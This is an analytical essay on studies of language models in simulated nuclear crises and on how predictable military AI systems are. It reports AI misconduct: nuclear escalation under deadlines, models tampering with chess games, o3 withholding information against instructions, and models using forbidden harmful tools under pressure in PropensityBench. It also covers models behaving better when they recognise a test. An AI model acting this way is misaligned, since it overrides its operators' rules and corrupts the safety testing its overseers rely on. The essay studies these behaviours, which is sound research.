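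*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on another experiment of 320 games, 20 for each combination of four models and four conditions. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. When the only change was that the models knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game did. Adding more players instead raised the rate to 81%, and letting the players communicate encouraged restraint. One model went to war in no more than 30% of games even with the extra players, but it went to war in every game with a known end.

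This experiment is much better evidence that a known end can cause conflict, probably through the backward induction that undermines cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. It also makes Payne's interpretation of his own deadline games more credible. But the four models do not form a series of increasing ability, so the experiment can't show whether more capable models respond more strongly to a deadline.

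### What the 95% measures

Payne's most widely quoted figure is 95%, but accounts differ on what it measures. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), first applies it to threats of nuclear strikes, then quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* reports that at least one nuclear weapon was fired in 20 of 21 matches, or 95%.

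In 20 of the 21 games in Payne's paper, both sides took some nuclear step, which could be as mild as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Also in 20 games, at least one side reached a value of 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use.

The ladder in his appendix shows that the second count is too broad for that description.

| Hidden value | Option | Does anyone fire a nuclear weapon? |
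|---|---|---|
| 125–350 | Warnings, forward deployment, a test explosion, threats against forces | Not at the enemy |
| 450 | Tactical strike on a military target | Yes |
| 575–725 | Strike on a homeland base, or several tactical strikes | Yes |
| 850–950 | Threat to destroy cities, or a final warning | No |
| 1,000 | Attack on the capital and population centres | Yes |

The 95% is the share of games that reached the rung of a tactical strike or a higher one, so it would include a game in which one side threatened cities and nobody fired. Payne mentions that players made such threats three times before anyone had crossed the tactical threshold. If these were in three different games, and nobody fired later in any of them, 17 of the 21 games (81%) would have had an actual strike. The true share is therefore probably between 81% and 95%. Some of those strikes may have been accidents, since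 Payne's totals for all-out war include GPT-5.2's two accidental ones.

The press release also describes crossing the tactical threshold as "less common" than nuclear signalling. This is consistent with the 95% rate, which counts games in which at least one player reached the threshold. Individually, Claude reached it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

### Concessions nobody made

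Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them. The most accommodating action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

Payne finds this alarming, and suggests that training may let models learn to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's rules are a simpler explanation. Concessions have lower values than every other action on the ladder, so a side that concedes loses territory to an opponent who does anything more aggressive, and the game has no treaty or compromise that could leave both sides better off. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would bring defections or further challenges. Although combat wore down each side's forces, the score didn't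 count civilian deaths, so only a model that gave weight to those deaths anyway had a reason to concede.

Opponents usually did not back down after a nuclear action. They de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which include warnings and threats. The rate was 18% for actions at 450 or above, although another table in the paper puts it at 14% (4 of 28). Payne's article for King's College London gives 25% as the rate after tactical nuclear use, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions.

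All three figures are low, but they don't show that nuclear threats fail to deter. Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional attacks, so there is no baseline for comparison. The figures also leave out any attack that an opponent decided not to make for fear of nuclear retaliation. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), about the same rate as after nuclear actions in general.

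### What games between models can show

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie, a war-gaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley, object to calling such experiments war games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that war games are meant to study human judgement. Human players bring professional experience, institutional habits and personal attitudes to risk, and they can discuss afterwards why they acted as they did. Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to replace the players with language models and treat the results as evidence about nuclear war.

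They accept that the games provide data about language models, so their objection does little to weaken conclusions about how AI systems behave. It is stronger against Payne's use of the results to challenge theories about states. For example, he argues that GPT-5.2's defeats despite its nuclear superiority are evidence against the view that material power decides conflicts. But his scoring rule gave territory to whoever escalated further, which may explain these defeats better than anything about states does.

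Panda and Reddie also explain how training data might lead models to escalate. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal with threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They voice their doubts in private, so those doubts can't appear in training data. A model that learned from this material would have a distorted picture of how leaders decide.

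This could well explain a general tendency to escalate. It explains the contrast in GPT-5.2's behaviour less well, because the model had learned from the same texts in both conditions. Those texts may, however, associate deadlines with desperate measures. Panda and Reddie also say Payne suggests that training on human feedback makes models escalate, but his hypothesis is that it restrains them until the pressure becomes too great.

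Payne does not appear to have published a reply, but he anticipated part of the criticism in his paper. He writes that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. He also stresses that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, respond to Panda and Reddie in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They think war games can include any kind of decision-maker, and suspect that the structure of a game causes the escalation. Their simulated crises turned nuclear only after they gave one side an explicit objective. Greater military power alone had not produced escalation. When they had earlier given the same side new tactical nuclear weapons, the models still found ways out of the crisis and didn't stage the nuclear demonstrations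 they had staged in the first version.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have settled the matter. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu of mostly hostile options. They propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying only whether the players choose from a menu and whether the game sets their goals. They warn that models may recite history instead of reasoning about the game. In their simulations of the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the game.

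### Earlier experiments

Concern about escalation by language models goes back at least to Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which partly replicates their experiment, eight nations controlled by copies of one model chose actions from a fixed list over 14 simulated days. Action scores ranged from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. One nuclear action therefore outweighs 29 peace initiatives, so a few extreme runs can dominate an average.

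*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results. All five models showed statistically significant escalation early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and most of the models took violent or nuclear actions only rarely. Payne's much higher rates of nuclear use may therefore be due in large part to his scenarios, which start in a crisis between two nuclear powers.

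The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat. They differ in capability, since GPT-4 is a stronger successor to GPT-3.5. They also allow a comparison of training, because GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to act as an assistant. But the fact that all five models escalated is not evidence that escalation increases or decreases with capability.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne says they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than people. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) say more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive and shift when the scenario changes. The 2024 study has a human baseline, which Payne's tournament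 lacks, but it does not compare weaker models with stronger ones.

### Changing the role, the wording and the language

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested single decisions on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to advise a state by choosing from a list of options. Varying the states and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

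The models' recommendations varied greatly depending on which state they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use an average of 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. The models sometimes cited actual policies, such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

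Changes in wording had smaller effects. Jensen and colleagues added sentences stating that the nation's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The additions raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and another Chinese model, GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

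Models often changed their answers even when nothing of substance in the prompt had changed. Each model answered each escalation prompt five times, with only the order of the options and the randomness of its output varying. All five answers agreed on just 43% of the prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Ability, objective and situation stayed fixed across these runs, so a theory based on those three factors could at most predict how often a model makes each choice. This inconsistency is also a reason for caution about Payne's tournament, where each pair of models played any one scenario very few times.

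*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in different languages. Each model advised a nuclear power in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The models were told that their leaders expected to win, and launching guaranteed victory. When the state was certain to win without launching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 12 of 30 runs in English, but in none in Japanese.

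The language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Given the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese, it often referred to moral consequences or millions of lives, which the prompt never mentioned. Writing out its reasoning in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, which resembles the drop in cooperation that Li and Shirado found when they made GPT-4o reason in steps. But the Japanese result suggests that the effect of reasoning on restraint can depend on the language.

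GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results give an idea of how much the test matters.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Advice in written crises (Jensen and colleagues) | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Open-ended games (Payne) | Reached the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Deadline games (Payne) | Reached the tactical threshold in 100% of games |
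| Opponent unable to retaliate, in English (Touchent) | Launched in 100% of runs |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, since a long game gives a model many chances to escalate and a single question gives it only one. The researchers may also have allowed GPT-5.2 different amounts of reasoning. But a range from under 2% to 100% is too wide to call GPT-5.2 simply restrained or aggressive.

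### Whether more capable models escalate more

Touchent's experiment comes closest to varying capability in a nuclear crisis because it includes several models from the same developers. The table gives launch rates in English.

| Model | Launching is the only way to win | Neither side is ahead | Already certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
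| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Launch rates among Anthropic's models do not rise or fall steadily with size, but the difference between the first and last columns grows from 3 percentage points for Haiku, the smallest model, to 57 for Sonnet and 90 for Opus, the largest. Among Google's models, it grows from 14 points for Flash to 47 for the larger Pro. In both families, the larger model was better at distinguishing a launch it needed in order to win from one it didn't. OpenAI Five similarly became more selective about its attacks as its play improved.

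GPT-5.2 is an exception because it launched every time. This was consistent with its instructions, since launching removed any doubt about winning and the prompt gave no reason to hold back. A capable model may therefore be selective only if its objective gives it a reason to avoid unnecessary strikes. The evidence for selectivity also comes from only five models, and in both families the smallest model is from an earlier release than the larger ones, so size and generation changed together.

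It is still unknown whether newer models escalate more or less, because none of these studies ran successive versions of the same model through the same crisis and reported how their escalation compared. Comparing Claude 2.0 in Rivera and colleagues' simulations with Claude Sonnet 4 in Payne's would not help, since the games differ at least as much as the models. Payne lists the question among those for future work, and says some of that work has already begun.

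## What can be predicted about a highly capable military system

A military planner can predict some things about a highly capable system without knowing whether newer models escalate more. The planner may have three separate questions: what the system could do, whether it will succeed, and which action it will take. A chess novice playing a strong program knows that it could make any legal move and expects it to win, but has almost no idea which move it will make next.

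### Knowing the result but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge recalled that when he tried to write about a mind far more intelligent than a human's, an editor told him that no one could. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* applies this difficulty to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a chess program gets stronger, we become more certain of how the game will end but less certain of the program's next move.

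A thought experiment on LessWrong separates the two kinds of uncertainty by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. An observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

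In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the analogy of a friend driving a passenger to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but confidently expects to arrive. That confidence is justified only if the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. If the friend doesn't want the passenger to catch the flight, the friend's skill doesn't help the passenger predict where they will end up, because a good driver can reach many places.

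We can expect a military system to succeed only if we know its objective and have reason to think that it is capable enough and understands its surroundings. Even if we know that it will probably succeed, we can infer little from that about its methods. In chess, every win counts the same, but a government that wants to hold a city also cares how many people die in the process.

A system's possible actions are easiest to predict when its surroundings limit them. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. The language models that tampered with their chess games could do more than move pieces, so the rules of chess were a poor guide to what they could do.

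### Judging advice that looks wrong

Move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol shocked expert commentators. Fan Hui, the European champion and a judge at the match, said afterwards that humans never play such a move because it is bad. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Fan later admired how the move connected AlphaGo's earlier stones. Many analysts came to see it as decisive, although some thought the game stayed balanced long afterwards.

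In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson (2024) expects systems that recommend plans to commanders to show what he calls "unpredictable brilliance". He attributes this partly to experience, since a later version of AlphaGo played itself 4.9 million times, and partly to the system's objective. AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of winning narrowly over an 89% chance of winning by a lot, whereas people like large wins and treat a large lead as a sign that they are likely to win.

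AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, which helps explain some of its surprising moves. The same kind of objective could be dangerous in a military system. If the system's only objective were to maximise the probability of capturing a bridge, it would choose a plan that caused hundreds more deaths to raise that probability from 89% to 90%.

A commander who receives strange advice from a system has to decide whether it has seen something she missed or made a mistake. Her answer should depend on how reliable the system is. According to an argument on LessWrong, when Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, we should mostly conclude that the move is better than we thought, but if RandomBlue, which moves at random, makes the same move, we should conclude that it is bad.

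Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of a system's recommendations are sound, and that 5% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones look wrong to the commander. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 49 sound ones and 12 faulty ones will look wrong, so advice that looks wrong is still sound about 80% of the time. But if only 80% of the recommendations are sound, the numbers are 40 and 120, and advice that looks wrong is sound only 25% of the time.

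Whether she should follow the strange advice also depends on how much she could gain or lose compared with using her own plan. If the advice is 80% likely to be sound, she should follow it unless the possible loss is more than four times the possible gain. If it is 25% likely to be sound, she should follow it only if the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss.

It is hard to know which reliability figure applies. Commanders will have trained with the system, but Simpson points out that training doesn't involve the real enemy, who will adapt during the war. The system's confidence may not help either, since KataGo's confidence usually stayed high until the cyclic attack had almost succeeded.

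A commander can sometimes check a premise of a plan even if she cannot judge the whole plan. In one of Simpson's examples, a system recommends sending a tank into a town. Commanders would normally send infantry, because enemy infantry could easily destroy a tank there. The system may have calculated that the enemy has almost no infantry nearby and that a fast tank could secure a crucial bridge. If the system reports that estimate, the commander can send a drone to look for infantry. Otherwise, she has little besides the system's record to judge the recommendation by.

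Simpson concludes that once a commander has confirmed that the system suits the situation, she has little left to do but accept its advice. Responsibility then shifts towards the institutions that tested and approved the system. This seems right for situations that closely resemble the tests. But in a new kind of battle, deciding whether the system suits the situation may be as hard as judging its advice.

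### Payne's forecasts from 2018

In his 2018 article in *Survival*, Payne expected AI to favour the attacker, unlike nuclear weapons, which favour the defender as long as they can survive a first strike. He thought that with mature AI, the attacker's initiative alone might be enough to overwhelm a defence. AI could also threaten weapons that now deter attack. Underwater robots that detect tiny distortions in the Earth's magnetic field, for example, could make it harder to hide nuclear submarines.

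Evidence from games only weakly supports this forecast. OpenAI Five overwhelmed human teams with fast, coordinated attacks. But the AlphaStar agents gave up early rushes when others learned to stop them, and in hide-and-seek the advantage kept shifting between hiders and seekers. Speed also helps defenders. The Phalanx, an automated gun that protects ships from missiles, can already fire without an operator's approval. Which side gains more from AI probably depends on how much warning the defender gets.

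Payne also gave a psychological reason. People tend to be loss averse. They weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so they fight harder to keep territory than to take it. A gamble with an even chance of gaining 110 or losing 100 gains 5 on average, but a person who counts losses double values it at 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 200 = −45 and refuses it. Payne wrote that AI is not susceptible to this tendency, and Simpson expects AI to be neutral about risk.

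Systems like AlphaGo are plausibly not loss averse, because they learn from a reward that doesn't distinguish between keeping something and gaining it. But a system that maximises its chance of winning still gambles more when it is losing, as people do, because playing safe while behind usually leads to defeat. GPT-5.2's late nuclear strikes under a deadline fit this pattern, so they don't show whether the model was loss averse.

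Payne's forecast is less convincing for language models, which learn from human writing and may absorb human biases. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made such models more or less willing to take risks, so their attitude to risk is not fixed at neutral. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, wording that raised the stakes also made some models recommend nuclear options more often. A proper test of loss aversion would give a model pairs of choices with identical outcomes, described once as gains and once as losses.

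Payne worried most about the gap between an AI's solution and the one people would have wanted. He asked whether an AI should act on what people wanted at the start, what they want now or what they might want in future. For instance, if leaders tell a system to protect their country's reputation, it might escalate before they can change their minds.

This forecast has held up best, although the evidence comes from simulations and games. The AI pilot won with head-on gun attacks, which human pilots may not use in training. o3 withheld information despite instructions to cooperate, which suggests that the gap can be even wider than Payne expected, since he had assumed that an AI would at least pursue the objective it received.

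Payne also predicted that a slightly better military AI could comprehensively defeat an inferior one, other things being equal. KataGo has lost to a much weaker program, which is a reason not to rely on this prediction.

### Planning for what an adversary could do

Military planners often prepare for what an adversary could do, because intentions are hard to observe and can change faster than an arsenal. Suppose an attack would cost a country 1,000 and a defence that prevents it costs 20. The defence is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 2%, so the planner doesn't need an exact forecast. But a pre-emptive strike that costs 500 would be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack were above 50%, and evidence of capability alone can't establish that.

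It is therefore reasonable to take modest precautions based on this kind of planning, but dangerous to take drastic ones. Precautions can also make matters worse if an adversary mistakes them for preparation to attack. For example, a country that automates its defences to react faster may also seem to be preparing to strike faster, and its rival may automate in response.

Capability can also affect intentions. As Payne argued, a state that expects fewer casualties may become more willing to fight, so a new weapon may be some evidence of how its owner will behave. But AI differs from other weapons when it chooses the action. A bomber has no disposition of its own, so an analyst needs to consider only the government's intentions and its control over its forces. With an autonomous system, the analyst also has to consider how the system interprets its orders.

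AI capabilities are also harder to assess from outside than missile forces. Analysts can at least try to count missiles, though the United States still worried about a Soviet "missile gap" in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Counting doesn't reveal the quality of an algorithm, which a software update may change overnight. Payne warned that uncertainty about whose AI is better could encourage brinkmanship, since each side might think it would win.

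The country that owns an AI system can put it through the same simulated crisis thousands of times, which it can't do with a foreign leader. Its rivals usually can't run those tests, so the owner may be able to predict the system's actions while the rivals have to plan around its capabilities.

### Why success in games may not carry over to war

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) doubts that impressive results in games reveal much about war. He distinguishes prediction, or filling in missing information from data, from judgement, or deciding which outcomes are worth wanting. A weather program can predict rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. In a video game, the designers have already made the judgement by fixing how the game is scored, and millions of earlier games supply the data. In war, people disagree about what they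 want, and past wars are few and differ from one another.

Lindsay considers whether war meets eight conditions that suit machine learning, which he takes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include large data sets, clear feedback and a task that doesn't change quickly. He thinks war rarely meets them. The main exception is tolerance of error, since armies accept that some bombs will miss, but this doesn't apply to nuclear operations. He adds that if AI speeds up war, it makes the task less stable and so harder for AI to learn.

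In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. He argued that its software would have to rely on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Programmers had often made military software reliable by fixing it in the field, and some flew out to ships by helicopter, but they would have no time for this in a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

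More recent systems have failed in similar ways. Military Strategy Magazine describes a DARPA system that was supposed to detect approaching people. Marines got past it by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes. The system did not recognise these ways of moving, so the marines could evade it without better technology than its designers had.

Games are less tidy than Lindsay's argument suggests, since StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide information and Diplomacy rewards players who fit in with others. Lindsay accepts that AI can work well on tasks that armies have made routine, as in logistics and administration. AI may also suit narrow combat tasks with standard procedures, and the practice dogfights in real aircraft show that at least some skills learned in simulation carry over to real flight.

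Language models also don't need data from many past wars to respond to a crisis, because they can read a description of it. Since Lindsay wrote, developers have built agents that do more than predict. GCSP's *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a shift from supportive tools to systems that can define and carry out courses of action for a user. Such systems may still lack good judgement. Jensen and colleagues' models often gave inconsistent advice about the same crisis.

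Lindsay's objection therefore counts most against predictions that a system will succeed. It is less reassuring about how the system will behave, because a government may deploy a system that is bad at war. If war differs greatly from the tests, even a disposition measured many times may not hold in war.

Enemies also have a reason to make war differ from the tests. Lindsay expects them to corrupt the data that AI systems use and to move the fighting into situations the systems weren't trained for. They might also attack civilians or prolong the war, because destroying robots doesn't show how much suffering the other side will accept. A system that wins nearly every battle could therefore lead to a longer war, and someone who predicted only the outcomes of battles would miss this.

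### When leaders delegate strategy

Lindsay expects people to keep making the important judgements, but leaders may hand them over to AI. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) of the research organisation RAND considers a world in which countries compete on the advice of AI models that are mostly playing against other models. He doubts that leaders will ever hand over everything, but he points to evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people let a model do tiring or uncertain thinking for them. Leaders might also be afraid to take back control while the other side was still acting at machine speed.

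Mazarr tried scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, letting them respond to one another's moves. The results suggested that AI strategists would make dozens of moves a day as they probed for an advantage. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could spiral towards conflict. Mazarr describes this evidence as anecdotal, and it doesn't show whether people given the same scenarios would have done better.

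Two models can escalate a conflict even if neither is reckless. If each side answers with a move 10% more forceful than the last, the moves become about ten times as forceful after 24 steps. At dozens of moves a day, this could happen before the leaders next met. Testing either model on a single exchange would show only a 10% increase.

The system's objective may add to the danger. Mazarr imagines countries seeking relative advantage, which is zero-sum. But two countries that both want to avoid war are in a mixed-motive game, so if they tell their models to maximise relative advantage, the models will be playing a different game from their governments.

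### Testing what a system would do

To predict a system's choices, researchers have to measure its disposition separately from its ability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) does this by giving language models simulated dangerous tools, so that a model too weak to carry out a cyberattack by itself can still choose a tool that would. The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biosecurity and chemical security. Each is tested under each of six kinds of pressure, such as lack of time or resources, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

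In every task, the model can use a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions state that both would complete the job, but forbid the harmful one and explain the damage it would do. The safe tool then returns an error every time, and the model is told that it didn't cause the error. It receives increasingly urgent messages to finish the job. The test ends when the model uses the harmful tool or the messages run out.

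Sehwag and colleagues found that, under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases, while OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate of the models they highlight. A model's general capability was largely unrelated to its tendency to misuse tools, which is more evidence against the claim that capability determines behaviour. Although o3 did well on this test, it was one of the least cooperative models in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason not to call a model simply good or bad.

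Tool names also affected behavior. OpenAI's o4-mini used harmful tools in 15.8% of cases when their names made the danger obvious and in 59.3% when the names sounded harmless, although the tools' functions and warnings were the same. A military model that avoids an option called "fire on unidentified aircraft" might therefore choose the same option if it were called "clear the corridor".

Because the safe tool never works, these percentages measure how often a model breaks rules when obeying them means failing at the task, not how often it would break them in ordinary use. They are still relevant to war, where the permitted method may often fail.

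Easy cases can hide a disposition that matters in close ones. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that prefers red objects and has to choose the pot with more money. A slight preference for red makes no difference if the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $200, but it can lead to the wrong choice if the blue pot holds $101. Similarly, two military systems could agree about every obvious attack but disagree about an ambiguous one.

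*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends this approach to more tendencies. To measure each one, researchers use instructions to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3, score its answers, and estimate its position on that scale. This could help a buyer compare systems, but because instructions can shift a model's behavior, the buyer has to test it with the instructions it will have in service.

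A more serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. Testers will see violations in 10% of tests if it recognises half of them, and in 2% if it recognises 90%. A new version could therefore seem five times as safe even though its behaviour in real cases hadn't changed.

More capable models can probably recognise tests more easily, so capability could distort measurements of disposition. Sehwag and colleagues used evaluation awareness as one of six kinds of pressure, and like the others it increased the use of harmful tools. This suggests that thoughts about testing can affect a model's choices, but it doesn't show how often models recognise a test unprompted. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in real use would be one useful check.

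### Predicting an air-defence system

Suppose a system protects an air base near a civilian air route and detects an unidentified aircraft. To predict what it will do, we need to know its objective, available actions, likely opponents, time pressure and model version. Let h be the system's estimate of the probability that the aircraft is hostile. With invented numbers, an attack that gets through counts as a loss of 100, and shooting down an airliner counts as a loss of 1,000. A missile fired now hits 90% of the time, and for simplicity, firing it adds no loss.

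If the system fires now, its expected loss is 10h from hostile aircraft it misses plus 900(1 − h) from airliners it hits. If it never fires, its expected loss is 100h. It can also wait until it has identified the aircraft for certain, but by then the aircraft is so close that a missile hits only 80% of the time, so the expected loss from waiting is 20h.

| Probability that the aircraft is hostile | Fire now | Wait for identification | Never fire |
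|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99 | 18 | 90 |
| 95% | 54.5 | 19 | 95 |
| 99% | 18.9 | 19.8 | 99 |

At 95%, a system that minimises its expected loss should wait. If the aircraft is too close for the system to wait, it must choose between firing now and never firing, and it should fire. Time pressure changes the system's action, as deadlines seem to have done in Payne's games.

Changing the objective has an even larger effect. If the system counts only damage to the base, firing now has an expected loss of 10h, which is lower than the other two options at every value of h above zero. The system should then fire immediately at any aircraft that might be hostile. Improving its accuracy would make it more dangerous to airliners.

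The effect of capability depends on which ability improves. When waiting is impossible, firing is better than never firing only if h is above about 91%. This threshold is the same whether missiles hit 60% or 99% of the time, because greater accuracy stops more attackers but also destroys more airliners in the same proportion. Better identification, however, can prevent a disaster by lowering the estimate for a particular aircraft from 95% to 5%.

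The available actions include anything that people must do before the system can fire. A rule that requires an operator's approval works only if the operator has time to think. Simpson imagines a defence that engages 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the strikes. Nobody could judge 200 targets per second individually, so we would have to predict the system's choices rather than the operator's.

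Opponents can exploit a predictable system. An enemy that learns the system holds its fire below 91% can send an attacker that imitates an airliner along the civilian route. If the owner then lowers that threshold, the enemy might try to trick the system into shooting down a real airliner. The hit rate from past tests may also be wrong for a new type of missile, as Parnas warned about an earlier defence.

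Even with all this information, the calculation shows only what the system should do under its objective. Repeated tests are needed to show whether it does so. If it makes no wrongful shots in 300 realistic tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 100 wrongful shots a year if 10,000 civilian aircraft flew past. The owner would need many more tests before trusting it near an airport, and would have to repeat them after each update to the model.
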